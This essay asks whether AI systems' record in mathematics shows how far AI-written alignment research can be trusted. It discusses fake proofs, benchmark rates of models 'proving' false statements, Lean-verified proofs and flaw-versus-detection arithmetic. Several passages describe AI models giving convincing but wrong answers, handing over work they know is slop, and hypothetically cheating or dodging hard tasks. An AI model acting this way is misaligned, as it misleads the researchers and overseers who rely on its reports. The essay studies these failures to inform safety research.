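# What AI's record in mathematics says about the quality of its alignment research

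## Why mathematics is used to judge AI-written alignment research

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. AI systems now do part of this research themselves, proposing experiments, running them and writing up what the results mean. How far people should rely on that work depends on how often it is wrong and how often someone would notice, and for much of it nobody knows either number. In mathematics, a proof is right or wrong, mathematicians have good ways of telling which, and AI systems have produced a great many proofs in the past two years. So people who want to know whether to trust AI-written alignment research often look at AI's record in mathematics, but they reach opposite conclusions.

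### Empirical and conceptual alignment research

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts the field by how people can evaluate the work. Empirical alignment research rests on experiments with models. One of Carlsmith's examples is a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues further trained language models on code with security holes and found that the models became notably misaligned. Other researchers can repeat the experiment. They may disagree about why the models became misaligned, but rival explanations usually make predictions that further experiments can test.

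Readers have to judge conceptual alignment research mainly by its arguments. Carlsmith's examples include a 2019 analysis of "learned optimization" by Hubinger and colleagues. They worried that training might produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and that this goal might differ from the one the training rewarded. Readers in 2019 had little to test this on, so they had to reach a view by thinking and arguing, with no experiment to check it against.

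The boundary moves over time, since more capable models have made some older theoretical questions testable. It also depends little on how hard the thinking was. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

### Slop

Slop here means output that looks competent but is wrong or empty, so the reader has to work to find the fault. The everyday meaning is much broader. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede et al., 2026) includes mass-produced internet images and defends some of it as popular culture. Two of the features the paper lists fit bad research well: surface competence with little behind it, and lopsided effort, since a short prompt replaces work that used to take skill.

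Abram Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) describes giving models technical problems and getting back proofs that looked plausible at first glance. On close reading, one step in the proof assumed what it was supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled Demski for a while, and the holes in proofs from OpenAI's o1 took longer to find. Demski worried that the output was getting more convincing faster than it was getting more correct, and that worry has outlasted those models, which are long out of date. If that is the trend, a better model could make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder for readers to find.

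John Wentworth argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that slop, work that looks right but isn't, is more likely to lead to catastrophe than scheming, which is deliberate deception by an AI system. In Wentworth's scenario, a company asks an AI of roughly human ability how to align a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Neither the AI nor anyone at the company intends to deceive, but the answer is wrong. It looks fine, so the company relies on it to build the superintelligence.

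### How people check a proof

Most proofs are informal, meaning that mathematicians write them in ordinary mathematical prose and readers judge them. The prose leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. For example, an author may write that the square of an even number is clearly even. A reader who doubts this can write the number as 2k and square it to get 4k², which is twice 2k². Checking an informal proof means doing this wherever there might be a gap, and for a hard theorem it can take a group of specialists. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), nine mathematicians verified the argument and wrote an explanation of it when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane in May 2026.

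Readers sometimes miss problems in published proofs. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of journal pages by about a hundred mathematicians. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found an issue in one of the published arguments while translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and had to work around it. Authors know that they can miss problems too. In 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to validate a complicated new proof, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts.

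A formal proof is written in a computer language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. The author first states the theorem in that language, using only terms that have exact definitions, and then writes a proof in which each step must follow from the definitions, the axioms or theorems that someone has already proved. If a step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof, however persuasive the accompanying prose is. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, adds that Lean's developers do not want people to trust a single checker. They recommend running the proof through several checkers by different programmers, because a bug in one will probably be absent from the others.

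Until recently, writing formal proofs was too laborious for everyday use. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. This changed with autoformalization, in which an AI system translates informal mathematics into a formal language. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days to generate. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the informal theorem, but this is usually much less work than refereeing the proof.

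In mathematics, people can normally establish whether an answer is correct independently of how convincing it looks.

### Where AI mathematics stands

As of December 2026, AI systems can prove theorems that had defeated specialists for generations. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found by working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, except for an easily described set. It bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

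Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). No team of referees could have got through it. One independent checker accepted the full formal proof in about 28 minutes, according to the log Sutherland kept on the day of release (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mathematicians could accept the theorem within a day because a machine could check the formal proof, but conceptual arguments about alignment have no version that a machine can check.

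### Why nobody can check a claim about a future model in the same way

To prove formally that a model will behave well once it is far more capable, someone would first need exact definitions of the model, its future capabilities and good behaviour, and nobody has these definitions. Demski thinks the field still lacks a good formal account of what it would mean to solve the hardest parts of the alignment problem.

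The other way to establish the claim would be to test it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explain why this does not work either. Nobody can safely run the direct test, which would be to put the far more capable model in situations where it could do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal workings, and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much the results tell them about the more capable model. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement a fuzzy task, one without clear criteria for success, whereas proving a theorem is a crisp one.

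There is a fact about how the future model will behave, but people learn it too late to help them decide whether to build the model. In other sciences, late answers usually do fairly little harm. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light waves, and experiment and relativity eventually corrected them without much harm done. But an alignment researcher who wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe may learn of the mistake only after a company has deployed the system.

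This problem affects only part of alignment research. Some failures are easy enough to measure that AI systems can work on them against a score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten of these, using public benchmarks and automated auditing tools. Even for these failures, the paper describes its measurements as only proxies for misaligned behaviour in real use, and warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

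### Two rates

AI has sped up the production of research more than it has sped up the checking. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of AI agents to work on several scientific fields. Within a few weeks, the agents had produced so much that the two researchers expected a full review to take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

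Two rates separate the quality of the writing from the quality of the checking. The flaw rate, f, is the share of the AI system's outputs that contain a serious error before anyone checks them. The detection rate, d, is the share of flawed outputs that checking catches before people accept them. An undetected error is a serious error in an output that people have accepted after checking.

Suppose AI systems produce N outputs. Then fN of them have a serious error. Checkers catch fdN of these and throw them away. Assume, to keep things simple, that they never throw away a sound output. That leaves N − fdN = N(1 − fd) accepted outputs, of which f(1 − d)N are wrong. N cancels, and so:

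share of accepted outputs that are wrong = f(1 − d) / (1 − fd)

The table works this out for 1,000 outputs. All the rates in it are invented.

| Flaw rate f | Detection rate d | Flawed outputs | Caught and discarded | Accepted | Accepted but wrong | Share of accepted that is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 300 | 285 | 715 | 15 | about 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 300 | 120 | 880 | 180 | about 20% |
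| 0.05 | 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 980 | 30 | about 3% |

With f fixed at 0.3, lowering d from 0.95 to 0.4 makes the share of accepted work that is wrong about ten times as large. Cutting f to 0.05 almost makes up for the weaker check. A perfect check (d = 1) brings the share to zero however sloppy the original work was, and with no check (d = 0) the share is f.

The detection rate depends on the reviewer as well as the work. Liu describes a number theory paper in which three leading AI models found no error over 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, a specialised checking agent running on an older model, then found one. Liu presents OSVerify as one of "our systems", so the case was chosen by people with an interest in it. It still shows that a review that finds no errors can mean little when nobody knows the reviewer's detection rate.

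The same arithmetic explains why people look to mathematics for evidence. Someone outside a field can't see f or d, only the errors that checkers caught, which make up a share fd of all outputs. In the last row of the table, that is 20 outputs in 1,000. Checkers would also catch 20 if f were 0.02 and the check were perfect, in which case all the accepted work would be sound. They would catch the same number if f were 0.4 and the check found only one flaw in twenty, in which case about 39% of the accepted work would be wrong. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from a count of known errors. For proofs in a formal language, d is close to 1, so the share that fail is a fairly direct measure of f. In conceptual alignment research, nobody knows d, so people have to guess f from other evidence.

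People disagree about whether mathematics is a good basis for estimating f, the flaw rate, in alignment research. Some think f must be at least as high in alignment research as in mathematics, and that d is lower too. Others expect the fall in f that they see in mathematics to carry over to alignment research. A third group thinks f in mathematics is weak evidence, in either direction, about f in work that nobody can check.

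## The view that errors in mathematics predict worse errors in alignment research

The clearest source for this view is Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, the early 2025 post about proofs that assumed their own conclusion. Demski tried to speed up research with the language models of the time and found them useful only as a sounding board. They could talk fluently about established mathematics but lost that fluency once a problem needed a little creativity, and Demski often didn't bother to read their answers.

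At least some of the mathematics Demski had in mind belongs to alignment theory. In the comments under the post, Demski mentions work on when one agent can justifiably trust another, and thinks models could help with it if they produced fewer fake proofs. A patient reader can find the faulty step in that kind of work. The worry is about alignment research in which an argument can be wrong without having a single identifiable faulty step.

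### From bad proofs to a disposition

Demski was puzzled more by the form of the errors than by their number. When the models couldn't prove something, they reached the conclusion anyway, by a clever-looking argument with a hole in it. Demski would have expected them to write mostly valid steps, with a few accidental slips, and get stuck. Most mathematicians write proofs for a fairly broad audience, so Demski reasoned that a model that has learned to discuss an area fluently should also have learned what a valid step in that area looks like.

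For example, suppose someone asks for a proof that every number of a certain kind is the sum of two primes. A model of the kind Demski describes would write two pages of correct algebra but, somewhere in the middle, "choose" two primes with the right sum, which assumes what it was asked to prove. A model that got stuck in the expected way would instead prove a few minor facts and report that it could go no further.

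Demski thinks models have "a very high preference for convincingness over correctness" when the two conflict. Demski partly blames training methods in the comments, but admits in the post to having several possible explanations for the fake proofs and no way to choose between them.

Most of the post is about what researchers should do about slop, and Demski doesn't set out the inference from mathematics to alignment research step by step. Written out, it would go roughly like this:

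1. AI models make confident errors in mathematics, where errors are easiest to catch.
2. The cause is a general disposition to give a convincing answer when the model has no correct one.
3. Alignment research gives this disposition more room, because fewer claims have to meet an exact standard, and readers catch fewer of the errors.
4. So accepted AI-written alignment research will contain more undetected error than accepted AI-written mathematics.

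One researcher's experience with models from 2024 and early 2025 is thin support for the claim about confident errors, but researchers have also measured how often models "prove" false statements. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used a model to turn each of 504 problems based on 2025 competitions into a plausible false statement, which a former olympiad medallist then vetted. One original problem asks for all functions that satisfy a certain equation, and the only one is the constant zero. The altered version asks for a proof that another function also satisfies it. Of the ten models they tested, GPT-5 did best, and it still "proved" 29% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70%.

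Those models are old now, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that models still often claimed to prove false statements in spring 2026. Over the previous year, average performance across the platform's tests had risen from 45% to 84%.

### Disposition or difficulty

The models may have produced fake proofs only because the problems were too hard for them. Difficulty alone explains why a model fails to find a proof, but not why it then presents a fake one. On such problems, a model may be unable to tell that its own step is invalid. If so, it isn't favouring convincing proofs over correct ones, and the fake proofs should disappear as it gets better at mathematics.

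For the problems that called for a proof, Petrov and colleagues checked whether each model could solve the original, true version. GPT-5 "proved" the false version 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.7% of the time when it couldn't, so difficulty accounts for a good part of the problem but not all of it. For another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, difficulty made almost no difference (42.4% against 43.2%). A small language model decided which of the original problems counted as solved, and its mistakes would tend to shrink the difference between the two rates, so the real effect of difficulty may be somewhat larger than these figures.

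Comparing models of similar ability also suggests that these errors depend on more than ability. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved about 48% of the original problems, but DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70% of the false statements and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.5%. Petrov and colleagues also lowered the rates substantially, though not to zero, with measures that included changing the prompt, which is unlikely to teach a model much mathematics.

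I therefore accept that there is a disposition, but the argument depends on its being general, and the evidence for that is weaker. The benchmark contains problems that call for a proof and problems that call for a final answer, and a model's rate on one kind was only weakly related to its rate on the other. If the tendency varies that much between two kinds of competition problem, its strength in mathematics is a poor predictor of its strength in an essay about the motives of future AI systems. The test also covers only one situation, in which a user asserts something false and asks for a proof of it.

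### Famous problems and routine work

The share of an AI system's proofs that are wrong depends heavily on which problems people give it. Suppose a model finds a correct proof for a share s of them. When it fails, it presents a false proof in a share c of cases and admits failure in the rest. Then, counting only the proofs it presents, the flaw rate is:

f = (1 − s)c / (s + (1 − s)c)

Here c is the disposition and s is ability relative to the problem. The table applies the formula to 1,000 problems of each kind, using invented rates.

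| Problems | s | c | Correct proofs | False proofs | Flaw rate f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 0.95 | 0.4 | 950 | 20 | about 2% |
| Hard research | 0.5 | 0.4 | 500 | 200 | about 29% |
| Famous and open | 0.02 | 0.4 | 20 | 392 | about 95% |
| Famous and open, with a more candid model | 0.02 | 0.05 | 20 | 49 | about 71% |

The disposition is the same in the first three rows, but the flaw rate rises from 2% to 95%. In the last row, the model admits 95% of its failures, and most of its proofs are still wrong. So a high error rate on famous open problems is almost no evidence about routine work, and it is little evidence about the disposition unless we also know how often the model admitted failure. False statements are a better test of the disposition because they have no proof, so s is zero and the share of statements the model "proves" is c.

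Real models also do worse as the problems get harder. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad and 74% on research-level questions.

Alignment research, like mathematics, varies in difficulty. Rerunning a published experiment on a new model is fairly routine, and an AI system that does routine mathematics well might have a low flaw rate there too. Predicting whether a training method will keep a far more capable model honest is more like solving a famous open problem. If AI systems seldom get such questions right, most of their confident answers will be wrong, even if they readily say when they don't know. This is a reason to worry about their answers to the hardest alignment questions, whether or not they are biased toward convincing answers over correct ones.

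### How much the conclusion depends on mathematics

Alignment research plausibly gives the disposition more room. Someone who writes about whether honesty tests on a weak model are evidence about a strong one can choose which considerations to mention and how much weight to give them, and no rule settles whether the choice was right. But the pressure to fake an answer may be lower there. A model asked to prove a particular theorem can only succeed or visibly fail, while a model asked about alignment can give a tentative answer. A tentative answer can still be slop, though, if it is empty.

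The claim that readers catch fewer errors in alignment research is better supported, at least for conceptual work, and it supports most of the conclusion by itself. If the first row of the earlier table of flaw and detection rates describes an AI system's proofs and the last row describes its alignment papers, then about 2% of the accepted proofs and about 3% of the accepted papers are wrong, even though the system is much more reliable at alignment research.

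Other invented numbers give the opposite result. If only 1% of the alignment papers are flawed, and reviewers are no better at catching them, about 0.6% of the accepted ones are wrong, which is less than in mathematics. So errors in mathematics matter to the argument only as a reason to doubt that the flaw rate in alignment research is low enough to make up for weak checking.

### The footnote about o3-pro

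A footnote in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* describes a disagreement about what happens as models improve. A colleague of Demski's predicted that o3-pro, an OpenAI model, would still produce subtly flawed proofs, but that Demski would need a team of mathematicians to detect the flaws. Demski disagreed, arguing that a good proof is one that people can verify. If reading the proof wasn't enough, Demski could ask o3-pro for a machine-checkable version and count it as a failure if the model couldn't supply one.

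I think this is a good answer for mathematics. It moves the burden from the reader to the model, so it still works when the model's prose has become too persuasive for the reader to judge. It has a cost, because the rule throws away correct proofs that the model can't formalize. In spring 2026, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, models still couldn't reliably use Lean on difficult research-level problems, so the rule would have thrown away a lot. But a mathematician who follows it loses some good proofs and accepts very few bad ones. (It needs some care even so: in *What comes with cheap math?*, from 2026, Demski describes catching several big gaps between what an AI claimed and what it had verified in Lean.)

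Demski doesn't argue, though, that careful reading will remain enough, only that mathematicians can demand a machine-checkable proof when it isn't. Conceptual alignment research has no machine-checkable version, so applying the same rule there would mean rejecting all of it, including whatever was right. Without the rule, the colleague's prediction stands, and it looks worse for alignment than for mathematics, because a team of mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof works, while alignment researchers often can't agree on whether an argument does.

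In empirical work, a weaker substitute is to ask the AI system for an experiment that would come out differently if its claim were false, and then have someone else run it. This helps with claims about models that already exist.

### Is slop just weakness?

The main objection in the comments is that "AI that produces slop" is almost another name for "AI that doesn't work very well". The commenter was responding to a scenario in which a future model, GPT-7, persuades people to adopt inadequate safety measures, and humanity dies out after further AI development. The commenter asks why an AI whose safety ideas merely sound good would have any better ideas for improving AI, and argues that an AI that produces only slop can't build a superintelligence and so can't bring about the disaster.

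The commenter thinks the danger is that building *some* superintelligence is easier than building an aligned one, partly because developers can use trial and error for the first. The commenter also expects that AI assistants will probably fail to solve alignment in time, and that it hardly matters whether they fail by producing slop, admitting that they don't know or working against their users. People can also talk themselves into a false solution without help from AI.

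Demski replies that developers can quickly test whether a proposed improvement works in the short term. An AI system may offer a hundred ideas, most of them worthless, and its developers can discard whatever fails the test. They can also train the system on the results, so it should produce less slop about short-term effects. Long-term effects are much harder to test. An idea that seems to work but does damage later will pass a short-term test, and so will a safety measure whose faults appear only in a more capable model. Demski deliberately avoids saying that AI is good at capabilities and bad at alignment, because distinguishing short-term from long-term effects seems more accurate.

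Demski gives the example of a software developer who tried a tool that builds whole applications from a prompt. The first few simple examples seemed like magic, but over the next few hours the developer grew less and less excited and decided that the tool's makers had optimized it for the examples people try first. Demski expects the same to happen with better tools over longer periods, so that people discover the problem after months or years.

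The commenter wasn't persuaded, and held that the ability to understand complicated subjects correctly is what separates superintelligence from current AI. On this view, that ability is more or less the absence of slop, so an AI that still extrapolated badly would hardly be superintelligent.

This objection seems right about superintelligence, but Demski's scenario only requires slop from the weaker systems that help build it. The mathematical evidence about those systems supports Demski's view. Models that scored 98% on an olympiad were strong, yet models of that generation still claimed to prove false statements. The objection is also partly right about weaker systems, since the more capable models that Petrov and colleagues tested generally gave fewer false proofs.

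However, the reply makes mathematics a less useful warning sign. If feedback removes slop wherever feedback is available, AI systems may stop making errors in mathematics while their alignment research stays as bad as it was. A good record in mathematics would then be little reassurance, though a bad record would still be worrying, because it would show that slop survives even in a field with excellent feedback.

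One can also be pessimistic about AI-written alignment research for reasons other than slop. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that by the time AI systems of a new, more brain-like kind can contribute meaningfully to alignment research, they will find it very easy to invent superintelligence. That would take only a little more iteration, while alignment would require difficult conceptual work and anticipating new problems. Byrnes expected language models, by contrast, to remain everyday productivity tools. They have since gone well beyond that in mathematics, so it is less clear that useful help with alignment has to wait for a new kind of AI.

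The case for reducing slop assumes that an early, powerful AI does much less harm by saying "I don't know" than by producing a convincing false solution. Demski accepts that the case depends on how AI companies would respond to such a candid answer. He agrees with the commenter that if the leading companies would keep going no matter what their own AI said about safety, sharing almost any insight that makes AI more capable would be a bad idea.

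## The view that success in mathematics carries over to alignment research

Demski complained about fake proofs in early 2025, and AI systems have since proved theorems that most people expected to stay unproved for years. Some people conclude that systems with this record could do good alignment research too. They have at least four reasons, each of which relies on something different carrying over from mathematics.

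### Ability, honesty and persistence

Transfer means that a model's ability or reliability carries over from the tasks it was trained or tested on to different ones. Ability is how often the model finds a right answer. Honesty covers whether it admits failure, reports its own mistakes and refrains from cheating. Persistence is working through a long, hard task without giving up or losing track. Any one of these could transfer to alignment research without the others.

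The earlier formula shows how ability and honesty affect the flaw rate. In it, s is the share of problems the model solves, and c is the share of its failures that it passes off as successes. Suppose a model has s = 0.9 and c = 0.02 in mathematics, and would have s = 0.1 and c = 0.4 in alignment research if nothing carried over. The table gives the results for 1,000 alignment questions. All the rates are invented.

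| What carries over | s | c | Correct answers | False answers | Flaw rate f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability and honesty | 0.9 | 0.02 | 900 | 2 | about 0.2% |
| Ability only | 0.9 | 0.4 | 900 | 40 | about 4% |
| Honesty only | 0.1 | 0.02 | 100 | 18 | about 15% |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.4 | 100 | 360 | about 78% |

Honesty alone cuts the flaw rate from 78% to 15%, though the model then answers only 118 of the 1,000 questions.

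Persistence raises s, but it also requires a way to identify a correct attempt. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts. In Lean, the kernel identifies the attempts that worked. Without such a check, about three of the 300 answers would be right, and the model would have to guess which.

### Solving old problems as a test

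A commenter on Wentworth's January 2025 post about slop asked whether AI companies wouldn't also be testing their systems on problems whose solutions are easy to verify. The commenter suggested that once the best systems were elegantly solving long-standing puzzles in physics or biology and making surprising, testable predictions, everyone would know they could produce more than slop.

Success in mathematics is a good reply to anyone who thinks that AI systems only sound competent. A system can't produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, just by sounding competent. If a system that has produced such a proof writes a flawed essay on alignment, the flaws probably don't come from a general inability to think about hard problems.

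Success in mathematics carries over to alignment research only if the ability also shows up in work that nobody can check. Wentworth replied that the same AI could produce breakthroughs in other fields and slop in alignment. A small calculation shows how a mathematical proof would change the probability of that. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to "good work everywhere", 30% to "good work only where people can check it" and 40% to "slop everywhere". Suppose a system has a 50% chance of proving some famous theorem if it does good work in checkable fields, and a 1% chance if it produces slop everywhere. If it proves the theorem, Bayes' rule raises the first two probabilities to about 49% each and lowers the third to about 1%.

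The proof substantially raises the chance of good alignment research, from 30% to 49%. All of this gain comes from nearly ruling out "slop everywhere". More theorems can't raise the chance above 50%, because the two remaining hypotheses predict them equally well.

The commenter's own examples would be somewhat better evidence than mathematics. To make a surprising prediction in biology, a researcher has to judge which considerations matter before any experiment settles the question, and conceptual alignment research needs the same kind of judgement. The commenter also asked for elegance, which the Riemann proof lacks. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the proof end to end. An alignment argument that nobody could explain end to end would be of little use.

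### Would a capable AI know that it was writing slop?

Another commenter on the same post argued that an AI at least as good at alignment research as the commenter ought to know when its work is slop. The commenter might write slop for someone who paid by the word and never read it, but would know that it was slop. The commenter also argued that an AI looking for arguments to please a particular group of researchers has to think about their psychology as well as about alignment, so it could hardly do this by accident. The commenter added that many of the failures Wentworth describes might not happen if the AI knew how such projects go wrong and actively tried to prevent it.

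This argument depends on honesty at least as much as on ability. An AI that knows its work is slop and hands it over anyway is deceptive rather than confused, which is no better for the company. Wentworth also doubted that the AI would know. A model can write what a mediocre researcher would write without considering that a better researcher would write something else, and Wentworth saw nothing in training that would make it try to do better. The false-statement benchmark gives this some support, since models sometimes "proved" a false statement even when they could solve the true version.

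More recent evidence comes from the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* quotes what the Claude agents wrote during the 11-day run. The agents reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, and on the last day one agent found that it had approved a false one. Its argument had cancelled a multiplication where cancelling isn't allowed. (On a 12-hour clock, for example, twice 3 and twice 9 both come to 6, although 3 and 9 are different hours.) The agent worked out what had gone wrong and decided to post a correction promptly.

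Later that evening, the platform, Prove2Me, marked the whole theorem as proved, and someone on the team asked excitedly whether it was now formalized. An agent replied that the platform had checked each piece separately, and that the honest description for now was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The recheck later succeeded.

This is the behaviour the commenter hoped for, but Claude chose most of the excerpts, so they can't show how common it was. The agent that had approved the false statement also found its mistake only after another agent objected. That morning an agent had reported a similar miss, which a colleague caught by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. In some excerpts agents catch their own slips unprompted, but always in work where a calculation could settle the matter, which is usually not possible in alignment research.

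Claude has been a worse judge of what AI can do. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a forecast in which Claude gave an effort of this kind a 0.05% chance of proving the hypothesis within 40 days and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The forecast didn't account for the possibility that someone was asking because the proof already existed. An error like this matters more for alignment research than a slip in algebra, because much of that research consists of judging what future AI systems will be able to do.

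### Training on ever more checkable tasks

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked Anthropic's chief executive what companies hope to gain from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Amodei answered by comparing two earlier OpenAI models. He said OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of text, mostly fiction, and it generalized poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, given a list of houses with their sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude statistical regression.

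Amodei thinks the same thing is happening with reinforcement learning. Companies started with competition mathematics, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. They expect a broad enough range of tasks to produce general ability, so they don't aim to cover every skill. Patel objected that by emphasizing verification, Amodei seemed to doubt that models generalize. Amodei replied that models were already generalizing substantially from verifiable to unverifiable tasks. He still had a little doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel, where models might only partly succeed.

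If Amodei is right, this is the most important of the four arguments, because it explains why AI's ability should extend to conceptual alignment research. But the comparison with GPT-2 has a weakness. GPT-2's training was broad in the way that mattered because the internet contains almost every kind of text. Reinforcement learning tasks with automatic scoring can vary widely, but they all have answers that can be scored automatically, and the hardest alignment questions do not. Adding more such tasks may be more like training GPT-1 on more kinds of fiction than like training GPT-2 on the internet. Amodei answered this with an observation from inside Anthropic but gave no figures for it in that part of the interview, so experiments on transfer are a better guide.

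The argument also says little about honesty. A model that becomes better at every kind of task may become better at persuading readers too.

Nine months later, Patel (2026) argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that mathematics is a preview of AI research. The essay is about making AI more capable. Patel expects rapid progress there because AI companies mainly want training methods that measurably work, whether or not anyone understands them. Mathematicians want understanding, so proving a long list of conjectures is only part of their goal. A system that works through well-defined problems is therefore even more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians, but this reason for expecting rapid progress doesn't carry over well to alignment.

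Conceptual alignment research is closer to the part of mathematics that Patel thinks AI has not mastered. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. Patel points out that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. But alignment researchers are still trying to state their problem exactly, which had already been done for the Millennium problem.

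Readers raised a related objection about AI development itself. One of them, Cindy Wu, wrote that someone has to define a metric before a model can improve on it, and that most of the work is turning fuzzy concepts into metrics that models can't game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that AI development already has good metrics, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters a new video game. Patel added that real advances improve many metrics at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented for translation but also worked for images.

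The transformer is an example of a *method* that generalizes, but researchers still had to train it on images before it could produce any. Amodei claims that a trained model would do well at a new kind of task without being trained on it. Alignment researchers need Amodei's version wherever they have nothing to train on. They can use Patel's version for failures they can measure, and they need no transfer where the work is already mathematics. For example, Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that the safety startup Resolution had AI agents formalize a theorem it uses to study how neural networks learn.

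Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, also expects success in mathematics to carry over to other work. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. If the gains extend only to testable work, companies will build more capable systems faster, but conceptual alignment research will get little help.

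### A model that neither gave up nor cheated

Three days after the Riemann proof was released, Snider (2026) replied in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* to people who saw the proof as a sign of danger. Snider agrees that AI will soon make similar leaps in AI research, but doesn't think this is a reason for more pessimism. Snider considers it lucky that AI systems became superhuman researchers before they could act independently across the wider world. This order may leave a period when AI is good enough to do safety research but not yet too dangerous to trust with it.

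Much of the argument concerns Claude's character. Claude could have declared the problem beyond its ability or steered Alpöge toward an easier one, and Snider doubts that Alpöge would have noticed. It could also have tried to break into the computers of Harvard's mathematics department to look for someone else's solution. As far as Snider knows, it did none of these things. Snider describes Claude as trustworthy and hard-working enough to leave alone on a computer for weeks. A model that got through 175,000 Lean files might also get through the work of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, where researchers try to match billions of internal patterns, called "features", with concepts.

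The Riemann proof is a poor example of unsupervised work. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes guiding the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta* report of months of repeated, expert-guided work. The Fermat run fits Snider's description better, because people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. But Claude was following a known proof, and its early attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, which tracked how statements depended on each other and helped the agents choose what to prove next.

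Claude has also needed help from people to persist. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August, in which Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. A staff member who isn't a mathematician asked it to try again, then mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Over the next day and a half, Claude and about 60 subagents proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros lie on the critical line, up from 41.6%. Claude did a lot of work with very little guidance, but it was sceptical at the start and might have stopped without the messages.

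The evidence about cheating is weaker. Snider relies mainly on the absence of reports of cheating. But Claude had nothing to gain from a fake proof, because the kernel would have rejected it, and nobody was known to have a finished proof to steal. Good behaviour when cheating can't work is only weak evidence about honesty in alignment research, where a convincing fake might pass.

Interpretability research would test persistence in a different way. The Fermat proof uses 29,511 theorems. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be 0.9999 to the power of 29,511, or about 5%. Lean made so long a chain safe because the agents had to fix each failed proof before they could rely on it. In a catalogue of a model's features, unlike in a proof, one wrong label needn't invalidate the others. Researchers can also test a label by checking whether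 the feature becomes active when the label implies it should. So an AI system could plausibly do a great deal of useful work here. But if the purpose is to show that a model has no hidden dangerous goal, even a small share of wrong or missing labels could include the one that would have revealed such a goal.

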